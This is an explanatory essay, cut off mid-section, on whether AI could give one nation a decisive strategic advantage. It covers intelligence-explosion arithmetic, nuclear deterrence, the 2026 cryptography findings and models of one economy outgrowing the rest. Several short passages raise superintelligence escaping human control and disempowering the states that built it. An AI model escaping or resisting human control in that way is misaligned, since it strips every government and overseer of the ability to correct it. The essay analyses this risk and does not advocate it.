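# Will AI give nations a decisive strategic advantage, and how have leaders in China and elsewhere read that possibility?

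## What would count as a decisive strategic advantage?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the phrase for discussions of artificial intelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He meant it to cover any project that might build a machine much smarter than people, whether run by a government or a small team. Strategists have since applied the idea to countries, especially the United States and China. Some argue that the first state to build far more capable AI could gain power that no other state could resist or undo.

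The argument has reached governments partly because companies are trying to build the technology. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that several American developers openly aim to build systems that outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) report that countries around the world have written strategies that treat access to AI as a source of national power. None of this shows that a decisive advantage is possible, and Patell and Guest think it "not at all clear" that it is. But they add that foreign governments may come to fear such an advantage, and perhaps act on that fear, while the technical question remains open. Evidence about what AI could do for a state therefore settles little about what leaders believe it could do, and vice versa.

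### The technology and the deterrent

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. A single general model can write, program, translate and do mathematics, whereas earlier systems did one job, such as playing Go. Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the largest models of early 2026 took more than ten billion times as much computing to build as the largest of 2010, and that the United States has more than five million processors dedicated to AI. They note that only a few countries produce frontier models, though many groups are not far behind.

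Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, though definitions vary. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines it as a system that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, counts a system as AGI if it can automate most of the tasks people perform. A system could easily meet the

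second definition but not the first, so the meaning of a prediction that AGI is two years away depends on which definition is used. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research, producing better AI that speeds up research further. Strategists care about it because it might turn a short lead into a very long one.

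The remaining term, secure second strike, comes from nuclear strategy and means the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a surprise attack. When two opponents both have it, neither can attack the other without expecting devastation in return. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) credits this condition, called mutual assured destruction, with limiting conflict between great powers since the late 1950s. The American second strike is secure partly because the arsenal is split across land-based missiles, bombers and submarines, its locations are closely guarded secrets, and the weapons, according to the legal and security publication Lawfare, are not networked.

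### Bostrom's definition and its narrower relatives

In the fifth chapter of his book, Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient" for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". He asks whether one AI project could get so far ahead of the others that it could dictate the future. In *Superintelligence 7*, her summary of the chapter, Katja Grace (2014) follows Bostrom in separating whether a project would gain the advantage from whether it would then use it to create a singleton, his term for a single decision-making agency for the whole world. The definition covers only the ability to dominate, so a state could in principle hold a decisive strategic advantage and leave its neighbours alone.

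Patell and Guest use a more demanding definition, which they take from forthcoming work by another scholar, Coates. The holder must be able to secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and Bostrom thought it may have had a decisive military advantage during those years, or been in a position to get one. His definition might have fitted if the United States could have used that time to stop anyone else from building a bomb. A monopoly that ends after four years fails the stricter definition because the holder does not keep its position indefinitely.

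In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use a narrower concept, "decisive military advantage", meaning the military superiority that the first state with superintelligence would have over states without it. They don't argue that superintelligence would deliver this superiority, but treat it as an assumption that anyone who wants America to race for superintelligence has to make. For the assumption to hold, they say, military capability would have to leap forward extremely fast, because gradual improvement would let other states start their own projects and keep up. The new capability would also have to undermine existing deterrents, in particular a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation.

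A state that met both requirements would be close to Bostrom's world domination, since nobody could safely refuse its demands. It might still fall short, because governing a population is a different task from defeating its army, and many occupying powers have struggled to govern after winning.

### From an ordinary edge to domination

These ideas can be placed on a scale. The lowest point is an ordinary edge, an improvement that helps one side until others copy or counter it. Pruet and colleagues give the electric telegraph as one example of a civilian technology with military effects. It let nineteenth-century governments command distant forces in close to real time, which was a large benefit, but rival powers could build their own lines.

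Lasting primacy, the kind the United States has held, is a stronger form of advantage. Pruet and colleagues attribute eighty years of American military dominance partly to spending on science. In 2016 the United States spent about $78.1 billion on defence research and development, more than seven times as much as all other OECD members combined. This comparison somewhat overstates the American lead, because the OECD consists mostly of rich democracies, many of them American allies, and excludes China and Russia. Still, few states have outspent their allies and competitors by so much for so long.

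Yet even with that primacy, Washington has never been able to dictate to Moscow or Beijing. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence is a key check on even technologically very powerful states that want to impose their preferences on less advanced adversaries. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that the United States might ultimately prevail over China in an all-out war, but will not risk the destruction of a major American city to find out.

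With a decisive military advantage, unlike with primacy, the threat to that city would no longer deter the holder, though the threat need not vanish. Patell and Guest say that the holder would have to bring the expected harm from retaliation below "unacceptably disastrous levels", and what counts as unacceptable depends on who is deciding. A leader prepared to lose a city would need a smaller technical lead than one who was not. Because the threshold depends on the leader as well as the weapons, it is hard for a rival to know whether somebody has crossed it.

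The strongest form is an advantage that no coalition could resist, which takes more than overmatching the nearest competitor. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI provides less than this, the winner of a race could not dominate the other nations, at least if they acted jointly, and they might catch up in time.

The power to destroy a rival is not enough for a decisive strategic advantage. The United States and Russia can already devastate each other, but neither can give the other orders. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the effective altruism site EA Forum, suggests that domination may require much more than the ability to destroy, since the holder might have to be safe from future attacks as well as existing ones.

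A state might move up this scale suddenly or gradually. In testimony to the US Senate Armed Services Committee in 2025, the policy research organisation RAND distinguished the abrupt arrival of a "wonder weapon" from a broader shift in the instruments of national power. Its example of a wonder weapon was a system so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyberdefences that a first strike would completely disable the enemy's ability to retaliate with cyberattacks. The slower shift could matter just as much in the end, but it would give others more time to respond.

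### Why the gap counts

"Advantage is necessarily relative," Katzke and Futerman write. The EA Forum entry notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to do so today. Advantage also depends on the rival. Steamships and the malaria drug quinine extended the military reach of European empires into places they could not previously hold, but steamships gave Britain no comparable power over France, which had them too.

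Whether AI lets a state dominate its rivals may therefore depend on the size of its lead rather than on reaching a particular level of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with numbered capability levels, though nobody knows how to measure such levels in real systems. They think people who favour racing tend to imagine a level at which AI gives a decisive advantage over anyone with weaker AI, even AI just one level down. There may be no such level. A state at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not a rival at level 29. So asking who gets to AGI first is incomplete without also asking how far behind the runner-up is at that point.

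Whether a lead of a few months is decisive depends partly on how AI capability grows. Pruet and colleagues contrast a world in which AI improves gradually as resources grow with one in which capability jumps. A country six months behind would have slightly worse AI in the first world, but in the second its opponent may already have crossed a threshold that changes what it can do. They also describe an intermediate possibility, "spiky" AI with extraordinary abilities in narrow areas such as cybersecurity, which might put a state far ahead in one kind of conflict and leave it roughly level in the rest.

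A strategic advantage also depends on who holds the capability. Grace observes that AI could become more productive than all of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different parties would control different copies of it. She calls this the usual outcome for new technologies. In a guest contribution to her post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. A great power starts with a far larger share of the world's resources and could do so with a far smaller increase, so the strong claim is easier to defend for a state than for a start-up.

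### Four conditions for the strong claim

Amadori and colleagues break the belief in AI dominance into three steps: automated AI research produces a lead that nobody can close, the lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage, and its holder uses the advantage to neutralise opponents. The first step contains two claims, that someone gets ahead and that they stay ahead, so four claims must all be true for the belief to hold.

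1. **One state gets ahead.** It must have better AI than every rival, in a form its government can use. At present companies build the leading American systems, so the state would have to buy, borrow or take over what they make.

2. **The gap stays open or widens.** It has to last long enough to matter, against rivals who can copy published ideas, steal a model, or train their own on its outputs, a practice called distillation. An intelligence explosion is the main reason for thinking a gap might grow instead.

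3. **The lead converts into power.** Better models have to become better weapons, more output or better decisions. RAND (2026) describes national competition in AI as five distinct races, and treats developing AGI, gaining military power from AI and adopting it across the economy as separate events. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

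4. **The holder is able and willing to use it.** Ability includes keeping control of the AI itself: a superintelligence that escaped American control could disempower the United States along with China, as IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* warns. Willingness is not automatic either. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to conquer the world, which *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of their interview, attributes to ethical, political and normative constraints.

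Because the claim needs all four conditions, it can be much less likely than any one of them. For illustration, if getting ahead had a 70% chance, and each later condition had a 70% chance if the earlier ones held, the whole claim would have about a 24% chance. Real estimates would not be so uniform, and the conditions affect one another. A very fast intelligence explosion would make it easier to keep a lead and perhaps to turn it into weapons. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the same speed would also raise the risk that no human group controls the leading systems, in which case no state would have the advantage.

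## How could a lead in AI become decisive?

The best-known argument that a lead in AI could become decisive comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts that states with superintelligence will completely dominate states without it. Amadori and colleagues found similar expectations, which they call the dominance doctrine, in the writings of AI executives and policy researchers. Together, the two works lay out a chain of reasoning from a small lead in research to control over other countries.

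### From faster research to control

The path to a decisive lead starts with AI that can do the work of AI researchers. The supply of skilled people now limits how quickly a company can find better ways to train its models, and no company can double that supply in a month. With enough chips, it could double a workforce of automated researchers by running more copies, which is how an intelligence explosion would begin. Chips and electricity might then become the main constraint, but Amadori and colleagues report that proponents expect AI to ease that constraint too, perhaps by helping to design and produce faster chips.

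The country that reaches this stage first should then extend its lead, because it has the best AI researchers when their quality determines the pace of progress. Amadori and colleagues describe an expectation that any gap can only grow from this point on.

Next, the leader turns its automated researchers to weapons. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of these researchers, each smarter than the best human scientist, compressing the military progress of the twentieth century into less than a decade. At that pace, an army with horses and rifles would have tanks in a couple of years, and supersonic aircraft and nuclear missiles a couple of years later. He also expects robot factories to let the leader build far more weapons.

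His evidence that such a gap would be decisive is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, mostly in ordinary equipment such as better sensors and tank sights. The example supports his claim about battles better than his claim about dominance. Even though Iraq had no nuclear weapons, the coalition stopped after driving its army out of Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein governed for another twelve years.

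Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence would also overcome rivals' nuclear deterrents, by finding submarines and intercepting missiles. If he is right, the leader could stop its rivals from ever catching up by shutting down their AI programmes, using force or the threat of it. He would prefer a bargain. The United States would wait until it was clearly going to win, then offer China and others non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for limits on what they build.

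In the same chapter, Aschenbrenner also says "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if an intelligence explosion is rapid enough, because the first superintelligent systems might be able to disable a rival's armed forces by hacking alone. This version of the argument doesn't require robot factories or a new generation of missiles, but it depends much more on how quickly AI improves.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

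A small lead in AI can become a large one if AI speeds up the leader's research first. Suppose Country A is 6 months ahead of Country B when A's AI starts to make its research 5 times faster. B continues at the ordinary speed and reaches the same point 6 months later. In those 6 months, A has made as much progress as would have taken 30 months at the earlier pace. A is now 30 months of progress ahead, measured at that pace, though B is still only 6 months behind by the calendar.

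| B's lag by the calendar | A's research speed | A's lead in ordinary progress when B reaches the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 times ordinary | 30 months |
| 6 months | 2 times ordinary | 12 months |
| 2 months | 5 times ordinary | 10 months |

Cutting B's lag to 2 months limits A's lead slightly more than cutting A's multiplier from 5 to 2. So a country that fears an intelligence explosion has good reason to stay close behind the leader, even if it can't take the lead itself.

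After that, the gap depends on how the multiplier changes. If it stays at 5 for both countries, the gap stays at 30 months. If it keeps rising as AI improves, the gap keeps widening, even though B follows the same path exactly 6 months later. Proponents have this second case in mind when they say that a lead can only grow.

Diminishing returns would shrink the gap again. Suppose A runs out of easy improvements after 6 months and drops back to ordinary speed, just as B's own fast period begins. Over the next 6 months B makes 30 months of progress and A makes 6, so the gap shrinks back to 6 months. A would have held a large lead only briefly, and would have had to use it in that time.

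B's own weaker AI may also speed up its research before it catches up. If B's research goes 1.5 times as fast, B covers the 6 months of ordinary progress in 4 months, and A's lead at that point is 20 months instead of 30.

None of these leads comes near the 20 to 30 years of the Gulf War. A would need a multiplier of 40 to turn a 6-month lead into 20 years of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner's main scenario, a century of military progress in a decade, implies a multiplier of only 10, so a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 or 30. Many AI researchers consider a multiplier of 10 plausible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts on what would happen once AI outperformed people at most tasks. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten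 times faster within five years.

This arithmetic alone can't support the claim about "mere months", which also requires a sharp threshold in capability that may not exist. Progress in AI research also differs from progress in weapons, so thirty months of AI research progress might translate into far more than thirty months of weapons progress, or into very little.

### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

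Until recently, people could mostly only speculate about the multiplier. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's performance data, computing use, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration.

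The estimate is imprecise. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be the ones where AI helps most. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If the company is right that this information could help competitors, part of its lead consists of secrets that would lose their value if they leaked.

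Still, the result surprised people who already expected fast progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculate that METR's figures imply a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

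At 1.7 times ordinary speed, a 6-month lead becomes a lead of about 10 months. That is useful but far from dominance, so the lead would become decisive only if the multiplier kept rising. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

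A few months of data can't show whether the trend will last, and the same forecasters have revised their views in both directions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, their group's scenario of a rapid takeoff. By November, they and their colleagues estimated that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the same scenario. The two comparisons use different measures, so they don't contradict each other, but they show how much a forecast can change with one new piece of evidence.

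Rendall and colleagues point to the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) as one of the strongest cases against an explosion. Thorstad doubts that self-improvement can stay fast for long. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A process with many parts also tends to move at the speed of its slowest part, so even if most AI research is automated, the remaining steps, such as waiting for a large training run to finish, may limit the pace. Computing also faces physical limits, and large increases in computing power have often produced much smaller increases in performance. METR's findings are some evidence against him, since these effects should eventually show up as a slowdown. But a doubling of speed now doesn't rule out his being right about the next few years.

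The mathematics behind this disagreement is fairly simple. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) starts from a standard model in which AI capability, A, grows at a rate proportional to A raised to some power r. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth is slower. If r is above 1, the model predicts infinite capability at a finite date.

A version borrowed from economics assumes that the number of chips is fixed and that AI does all the research. In this version, A measures how efficiently AI uses its chips, and r equals 1 + λ − β. λ measures how much extra researchers contribute, and it falls below 1 when they duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Growth keeps accelerating if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Thorstad's first objection is in effect that β is large.

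Ord then argues that models of this kind make a vertical curve look too easy to reach, because they treat improvement as continuous. Real AI systems improve in rounds: researchers design a model, train it and use it to help build the next. He calls the length of a round the generation time. If every round takes at least a week, for example, at most 52 fit into a year, so capability can't become infinite in that year however much each round adds. The curve can become vertical only if the length of the rounds shrinks towards zero. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, gave an example in 1985 in which computers double in speed after two years, then after another year, then after another six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times could shrink in this way.

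This conclusion is narrower than it may seem, because growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. In Ord's model, this happens whenever the gain from each round of self-improvement rises more than in proportion to capability. A state doesn't need infinite capability to overwhelm another. Ord warns that self-improving AI would widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. A rival six months behind is one generation behind if each generation takes six months, but six generations behind if each takes a month.

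### A large lead without an explosion

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, argued in his 2019 essay *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that even a slow, or "soft", takeoff could produce a decisive advantage. "Takeoff" means the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. In a soft takeoff, this takes years, and the whole world changes along the way.

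He argues that a lead of the same number of years matters more when technology advances faster. Ships changed so slowly in 1800 that a warship two years out of date was about as good as a new one. If technology advanced at ten times the ordinary pace for a decade, a country two years behind would be fighting with equipment that was, by ordinary standards, twenty years out of date. A national lead of a year or two, of a kind that has often existed in the past, would be enough if it lasted into a period of much faster change. The argument doesn't require a sudden jump or a single laboratory that outgrows the rest of the world.

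The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the leader stays the same amount of time ahead. AI that speeds up research might also speed up copying, by helping the follower reconstruct a method from a few published hints or break into the leader's computers. If progress became four times as fast while the lag fell from two years to six months, the gap would still equal two years of progress at the original pace. Theft could cut the lag much further. Lifland and colleagues, who expect an explosion in AI progress, also expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for an automated AI researcher built in the near future, and maybe the model itself.

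### Turning a lead into power

If the gap opens and stays open, the leader still has to turn better AI into power. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concludes that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A state would have to find specific valuable tasks that AGI can do more cheaply than the alternatives. CNAS adds that turning AGI into power might sometimes prove unworkable.

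It lists five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China:

1. Its economy could grow faster and produce more.
2. It could gain more control over the information that people around the world receive.
3. Its armed forces could do things they could not do before.
4. The AI could pursue the wrong goals on a large scale, or escape human control.
5. All of this could have further effects on politics.

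Most versions of the dominance argument focus on new military capabilities, supported by economic growth. But AGI can also weaken the state that gets it first. A government that lost control of its AI would be worse off than one that had never built it. The political effects could also be damaging, and CNAS recommends programmes to cushion AGI's impact on society and preserve social cohesion. It also advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China builds it first, which implies that a country that comes second could still catch up.

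The conversion step also takes time, which the lead arithmetic leaves out. A's 30 months of extra progress are research results, and A has had only 6 calendar months to use them. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even the most brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they can be put into practice. Governments have to sign contracts, factories have to retool, and crews have to train. If a new missile defence takes four years to build and B is six months behind, B will know how to build one long before A has finished.

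There are two ways around this. Robots could make production much faster, which is why Aschenbrenner's longer scenario includes an industrial explosion. Or the advantage could come from something that needs almost no production, most obviously software. A cyberattack can be ready to use as soon as somebody has written it.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

The closest real case so far is of this second kind. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so no software update to the existing cryptography can remove them. They don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, and the companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate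 threat to the public. The statement gives no details of the methods.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had already told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to the new standards. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the agency's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later. It also quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two of the most common families of encryption.

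The government went further in private, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). At least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, had told the NSA that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics of encryption. They had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration reportedly asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. The NSA has since disputed reports that it requested a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

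A state that used AI research to find a way to secretly read its rivals' communications would gain a serious advantage without building a weapon. This possibility gives some support to the faster version of the dominance argument. It also illustrates CNAS's point about cost, because a capability is less valuable if each use requires enormous computing power.

Other features of the case suggest that such an advantage would be hard to keep. Two companies made discoveries of this sort independently within months, so a third group slightly behind them might well do the same. The companies observed that "American labs are not the only research labs". The new standards already offer a defence, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to them by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Slower organisations will stay exposed for longer, and nothing can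 protect messages that an adversary has already intercepted and stored.

The United States also gave up part of whatever advantage it had by warning everyone about the weakness. Its banks, companies and agencies depend on the same mathematics as everybody else's, so it couldn't warn them without also warning Moscow and Beijing. A country less exposed to the weakness, or more willing to leave its own firms at risk, might have kept quiet. Even then, being able to read a rival's messages would have fallen far short of being able to disarm it.

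### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The American nuclear monopoly is the usual test case for whether a state would use a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence will create a situation "unseen since the advent of the atomic era".

The American monopoly on atomic weapons did not give Washington control over the Soviet Union. In 1946 Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, a US proposal to put atomic energy under international control. In February 1948 communists backed by Moscow took power in Czechoslovakia. That June the Soviet Union blockaded the western sectors of Berlin, and President Truman responded by supplying them by air. Some people in the West favoured using the monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening war to make Moscow accept international control, but Truman's government never issued that threat.

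Moral and political restraint, which Winter-Levy and Lalwani emphasise, partly explains why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it had a nuclear monopoly. But the American advantage was smaller than the word "monopoly" suggests. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and around fifty in mid-1948, and it lacked the aircraft and trained crews to deliver many of them quickly. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. American leaders may therefore have held back mainly because they doubted an attack would work, which makes the case weaker evidence of restraint than it first appears.

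The monopoly also ended sooner than Washington expected. American intelligence had considered 1953 the most probable date for a first Soviet test, but the Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949. It was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, because Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had passed on the design. A leader in AI could likewise underestimate a rival whose progress it can't see. A stolen model would also be much easier to use than a stolen bomb design, which still required reactors and years of work.

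In other respects AI might be easier to exploit than the bomb was. Each early bomb required scarce plutonium, whereas a state with enough chips can run many copies of a model as soon as it has the model. The bomb was also useful for little except mass killing. If AI let a government disable an opponent's forces with few deaths, much of the moral and political pressure that restrained Truman would disappear. That government also might not be a democracy, or might believe that its rival would strike once it caught up.

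Truman, however, faced an opponent with no nuclear weapons. A state that wanted to use an AI advantage against Russia or China today would have to be confident that it could stop nuclear retaliation, without ever having tested its methods in a real war.

The period is also an awkward precedent for the bargain Aschenbrenner proposes. He argues that the United States used its lead in nuclear technology to build a non-proliferation regime, and could do so again with superintelligence. But the offer Washington made during its monopoly, the Baruch Plan, failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the Soviet Union helped write, opened for signature in 1968, when five countries already had the bomb.

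## Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country might gain a decisive strategic advantage without fighting if its economy grew so much faster than others that it produced most of the world's output. Tom Davidson explores this route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he describes as speculative and tentative. A country with nine-tenths of world output could build more weapons, and more of everything else, than all its rivals combined. Davidson sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop it, which is a large omission because no country could hide growth on that scale.

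### Why AI might pull economies apart

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same percentage rate, their relative size stays the same. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one today and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

AI that could do all physical and mental work might break this pattern. A country can already spend its output on more machines, but it can't buy more workers, who take about twenty years to raise. If robots and AI did the work, the country could add labour by spending its output on more of them. The added labour would produce more output, which could be spent on still more labour. The growth rate would then rise as the economy got bigger.

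Davidson models this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the speed. Suppose Country A's economy starts twice as large as Country B's. By the time A's has grown tenfold, B's has grown by a factor of only 1.8, so A's is 11 times as large. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it holds only until growth hits physical limits.

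Davidson thinks one country could end up with nearly everything only if output doubled every couple of years. He considers this possible, though he notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives better than even odds of an intelligence explosion this century, perhaps starting within a decade.

### How long it would take

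A simpler calculation shows how much depends on the difference in growth rates. Let s be the leader's share of world output, s₀ its starting share, and d the growth gap, meaning the leader's growth rate minus everyone else's. After t years:

s/(1 − s) = s₀/(1 − s₀) × e^(dt)

The left side is the leader's output divided by the rest of the world's. This ratio is 0.35 for a country with 26% of world output and 9 for a country with 90%, about 25.6 times as high. The natural logarithm of 25.6 is 3.24, so growing from 26% to 90% takes 3.24/d years.

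| Growth gap (d) | Years from 26% to 50% | Years from 26% to 90% | Leader's doubling time if others grow at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 35 | 108 | 12 years |
| 0.2 | 5 | 16 | 3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 months |

The starting share matters much less than the gap in growth rates. Davidson puts the United States at about 25% of world output, and starting from that share would lengthen the slowest case from 108 years to 110. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding puts China's economy at around 65% of the American one in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews of his book with his reply. China would then start at about 17% and need 19 years instead of 16 in the middle case. These shares use market exchange rates. Adjusted for China's lower prices, its economy is already larger than the American one.

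A gap of 0.03 doesn't require revolutionary technology, but it has to last for more than a century. Countries have sustained larger gaps for decades. China grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1990 to 2019, as David Kang points out in the same set of reviews. But China was catching up and could adopt what others had already invented. A leading country would have to sustain the gap through its own inventions, without other countries copying them.

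A gap of 0.2 would need something close to explosive growth, which Davidson (2021) defined in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* as growth of 30% a year, ten times the world's average rate since 1900. One country would have to grow at close to that rate for 16 years while the others carried on as before, which gives rivals a long time to buy, copy or steal whatever the leader has.

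A gap of 1 would leave rivals very little time, but it would require the leader's factories and robots to reproduce themselves within months. Davidson estimated that, soon after AGI, physical capital would double in about a year. If output kept pace with capital and the rest of the world grew at 3%, the gap would be about 0.66 and the leader would reach 90% in five years. He has since said that faster doubling is more plausible than he first thought, because AI may improve a great deal before the robots arrive.

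In all three cases, one country outgrows the rest only if the others don't get the same boost from AI. If AI made every economy double every year, d would be zero and no country's share would change.

### Trade and the need for half the world's output

Davidson's first model leaves out trade between countries. In reality, countries that trade with each other grow together, so the rest of the world, with 75% of output, could form a bloc and outgrow the United States. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

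He thinks the leader in AI could get there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, he says, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The American share is already 25%, so it can't rise eightfold, and the comparison only works if the increase applies to the ratio in the formula above. American output is now about a third of everyone else's. Eight times that would be about 2.7 times everyone else's, or 73% of the world total.

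The historical comparison overstates how easily one country could outgrow the rest of the world, though. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain's share of world output took 170 years to rise from roughly 3% in 1700 to 9% in 1870. A threefold rise in the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would take the United States to exactly 50% of world output, where it could only just begin to pull away.

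A group of countries could start much closer to the goal. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output, and Davidson thinks the growth route is most likely to work for a bloc like this that excludes authoritarian countries from advanced AI. But then no single state would hold the advantage, and the bloc's members would have reason to worry about each other. If 51 people out of 100 can shut out the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later shut out the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold the bloc together.

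Leaving the world economy would also reduce a country's output. No country can make advanced chips by itself, and the United States would have to relearn what the Dutch firm ASML knows about building the machines that print them. Davidson imagines a sudden break in which every country's output falls to a third of its previous level, leaving each country's share of world output unchanged. If the leader depended more on imports than the others, its share would fall. He considers a gradual separation more plausible, and notes that a country expecting to double its output every year might accept a short setback.

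A country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by claiming the resources of the solar system before its rivals caught up in technology. Those resources are vast, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of them.

### Copying the leader

Davidson is fairly convinced by the objection that followers can copy technologies the leader worked hard to develop. Chips, phones and robots are especially hard to protect, because anyone who obtains one can take it apart. The leader's companies would want to sell their products abroad, and its government would have to stop many of those sales, which would make its citizens poorer. He doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do this, unless a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the state.

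A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks, spying and copying happen at a human pace, so they might be too slow to matter once a country is deep into an intelligence explosion. The commenter thinks that with a head start of years, or perhaps months, even a small nation could outgrow everyone else unless others attacked or blockaded it. But AI may speed up copying as well as research.

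### Ding's case for adoption over invention

Copying matters even more if Ding is right about why great powers rise. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gained economic leadership by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, whether or not they invented it. Such a technology, like electricity, has uses in most industries. The rival view, which he calls the leading-sector theory, is that power goes to whoever dominates the most important new industries.

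He tests the two theories against three industrial revolutions:

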